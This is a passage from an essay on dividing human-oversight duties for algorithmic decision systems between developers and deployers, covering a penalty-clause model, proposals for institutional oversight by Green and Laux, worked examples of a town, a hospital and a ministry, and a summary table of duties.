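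The payment a firm promises for failed work has to exceed the client's loss, because clients cannot always prove that the work failed. Suppose a client could normally prove 85 percent of failures, but checks the work with an AI built on the same model as the firm's, which makes the same mistakes. If this reduces the share the client can prove by two fifths, to 51 percent, the payment must be about twice the loss (1 ÷ 0.51) to compensate clients on average. The firm must also be able to pay that much, and a court must be willing to enforce it.

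English courts refuse to enforce a penalty that is out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects. The model assumes that a court will enforce a payment of up to four times the loss if it accepts human backup as such an interest, and will otherwise award only the loss itself. It also assumes that the court accepts this interest only when a promise of that kind would really distinguish capable firms from the rest. Finally, it assumes that the payment needed to do this varies from case to case. This leads to the formula

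m′ = 1 + 3 × F(m)

where m is the multiple of the loss that people expect courts to enforce, F(m) is the share of cases in which that multiple is large enough to identify capable firms, and m′ is the multiple that courts then enforce on average.

If people expect courts to enforce twice the loss, the promise works in about 46 percent of cases. Courts then enforce an average of 2.38 times the loss, so expectations rise until they reach four times the loss. If people expect only 1.5 times the loss, the promise works in about 1 percent of cases, the average falls to 1.03, and expectations soon drop to one. The tipping point is 1.77 times the loss. Below it, promises give no evidence about a firm's staff, so courts see no interest worth protecting.

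A temporary loss of insurance can therefore do lasting damage. Suppose insurers withdraw cover and firms can pay only 1.5 times the value of the work. Expectations recover if this lasts for one round of the model, but if it lasts for three, they fall below the tipping point and keep falling even after the cover returns. When the model includes random shocks, expectations can eventually recover from this decline, but it can take hundreds of rounds or more unless the shocks are large.

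The proof checker Lean has verified part of the mathematics, including the result that, without random shocks, expectations do not recover once they fall below the tipping point. It has not checked the condition for a tipping point to exist, or the recovery times with random shocks. The assumptions are also open to doubt. The paper's author, Andreas Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, took his numbers from legal sources and assumed ranges instead of estimating them from contracts, and he knows of no court that has recognised human backup as a legitimate interest. He also finds that the harm is limited, because firms can draft contracts that achieve much the same result without a penalty clause.

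The model concerns promises by firms and does not support fining individual overseers. A caseworker could not pay several times the loss from a serious error, and she does not decide how much training or time she gets. Promises by firms would also do little for the cleaner directly, because she has no contract with the developer. The county could ask the developer to pay if the published detection rate proved false, but the cleaner would still need a way to recover her own losses.

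### The case for institutional oversight

Green thinks all these arrangements rely too much on people checking individual outputs. He reads the evidence as showing that people cannot reliably do what policies requiring such checks expect of them. He also argues that these policies make faulty algorithms look safe and shift responsibility from agency leaders and vendors to frontline staff. For example, Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for jobseekers as objective and precise but, when criticised, called it merely a "second opinion" for staff to review.

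Better overseers would not solve the whole problem. Green argues that if an algorithm violates people's rights even when it is accurate, good checking might only make the algorithm harder to oppose. Crootof and colleagues criticise the habit of adding a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses, which they call the "MABA-MABA trap". Policymakers who do this tend to forget that a person and a machine may behave differently together than either does alone.

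Green's proposal has two stages. In the first, the agency has to justify using the algorithm at all. Some uses, such as predictive policing, might be off-limits however accurate the system is. For the rest, the agency considers how much individual judgment the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

- If the decision needs a lot of judgment and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone.
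- If it needs little judgment and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most of the work.
- In the mixed cases, people should decide alone unless tests show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

A program could average the cleaner's wages because that needs no judgment, but deciding whether she hid income on purpose needs a great deal of it. An agency that wanted people and an algorithm to make such decisions together would first test how they work together with members of the public in a laboratory, then with practitioners, and keep monitoring them after launch.

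In the second stage, the public or an elected body decides whether the agency may go ahead. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could publish their plans, take comments and explain how they responded, as they already do for new regulations.

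The first flaw Green identifies is less general than he suggests. He treats Allegheny County's screeners, who corrected many faulty scores, as an exception, but the Douglas County teams also resisted scores they disagreed with. More importantly, a council approving a tool in March cannot check the cleaner's payslips from October. Green partly accepts this, since he says that simply removing human oversight is not the answer. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* also calls oversight a necessary safeguard but questions the AI Act's assumptions about it.

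Laux gives a fuller answer by asking how to design oversight for people who are likely to fail. His model is democracy, which earns trust partly by not relying on the goodwill of those in power. He proposes six principles:

- Institutions justify their human oversight with evidence that it works.
- Auditors rotate, so that they do not come to depend on the companies they audit.
- Groups make some decisions, which limits the influence of any one biased or corrupt member.
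- No institution gathers too much power, and others can check its work.
- People can appeal and hold overseers to account.
- The public can see how the oversight works and how well overseers perform.

These principles can conflict. Auditors who rotate often may never learn a system well, and groups can amplify their members' errors. Laux also notes that two people are almost always too few to gain accuracy by pooling their judgments, so the AI Act's two-person rule for some identifications would need a third person if it is meant to improve accuracy.

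He supports Green's demand for tests where people agree on the right outcome, such as fewer deaths. He is more cautious about fairness, because a precise score can hide a disagreement about values. A test could count the payments the county wrongly stops, but it couldn't settle how many are acceptable for each fraud caught.

Institutional oversight also takes time and expertise. A council with 30 items on its agenda could approve a report nobody had read, which would be another token review. But the public could at least challenge the report and vote out a council member.

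### A town, a hospital and a ministry

Suppose a small town buys a tool that checks applications for rent relief. The tool sends 20 flags a day to two clerks, who together have three hours a day to check them. If each check takes 25 minutes, they can do seven. Giving the town all the duties would not help, because nobody there can test the software. The developer can test it but can't supply the five more hours of checking needed each day. A conditional rule would reveal the shortage before the town signed, and the town could then limit the tool to seven flags a day or share reviewers with its neighbours.

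The council may know as little about software as the clerks do, so a state agency should check the developer's figures once on behalf of all towns. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) sees procurement as the stage at which governments can set limits, and wants vendors to show how their systems respect those limits before they win a contract. A small town could copy such requirements from a state template instead of writing its own.

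Suppose a hospital connects a general language model to its patient records to draft discharge summaries. An agent built on another company's model involves two regulated things, the model and the system, which may have different providers (Nannini et al.). The hospital both develops and deploys its system, so it cannot blame an outside company for a poor screen or missing tests. But only the model's maker can say how the model has changed. The maker should have to announce updates in advance, because an update could immediately make the hospital's tests out of date.

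The conditional rule would also make the hospital reconsider how much it expects to save. Suppose it needs 40 summaries a day, and a doctor takes 15 minutes to write one or 12 to check a draft against the records. Writing them all takes ten hours a day, and checking them properly takes eight. If the hospital budgets only four minutes per draft, most of its expected savings come from not checking. Its doctors already face malpractice claims, so they could become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for errors they had no time to catch. A better design might copy allergies and prescriptions directly from the records, which would leave doctors less to check.

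Duties should fall differently when a ministry builds a system and makes its local offices use it, as Poland's did for profiling. The local offices employ the overseers, but they cannot refuse the tool or change its formula, and they have little control over their budgets. Making them responsible would leave entire offices liable for failures they could do little to prevent. The usual objection to giving developers more duties is weak here, because the ministry can see the workloads and probably pays for the staff. If the ministry's own tests showed that a proper interview took half an hour, and it funded only five minutes, the ministry would be breaking the conditional rule.

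But the ministry would then be judging its own figures. The case for institutional oversight is strongest here because one bad decision affects every office in the country and no buyer can switch to another supplier. Parliament or an independent body should approve the system, and local offices should be able to suspend it and report faults without losing funding.

The right division of duties therefore depends on who controls what. For a product that many organisations buy, conditional duties seem the best starting point, with independent checks of the developer's figures. A public body should also need outside approval when it makes decisions about people who cannot go elsewhere. The table shows the main duties under each position.

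| Duty | Deployers bear the duties | Developers bear more | Conditional duties | Institutional oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Deployer tests the system before using it | Developer tests it and fixes faults for all users | Developer tests review time, skill and error detection; deployer checks that the results hold locally | Agency tests the system together with its overseers and publishes the evidence |
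| Interface | Deployer chooses a system its staff can use | Developer designs it to make errors easy to see | Developer designs it and tests it on people like the deployer's staff | Agency shows that it improves decisions |
| Staffing | Deployer | Deployer, but developer designs for foreseeable overload | Deployer proves that it has the hours the developer says are necessary | Agency leaders justify their plan to an approving body |
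| Training | Deployer | Developer explains how the system fails; deployer gives staff time to learn | Developer states the skills required; deployer shows, repeatedly, that staff have them | Agency shows that its training works |
| Monitoring | Deployer | Developer, using reports from deployers | Deployer tests its staff and reports faults; developer updates its figures | Agency monitors results; independent auditors check them |
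| Stopping | Deployer | Developer corrects or withdraws a faulty system | Deployer stops if time or skill falls short; developer withdraws figures that prove wrong | Approving body can refuse permission; the law bans some uses |
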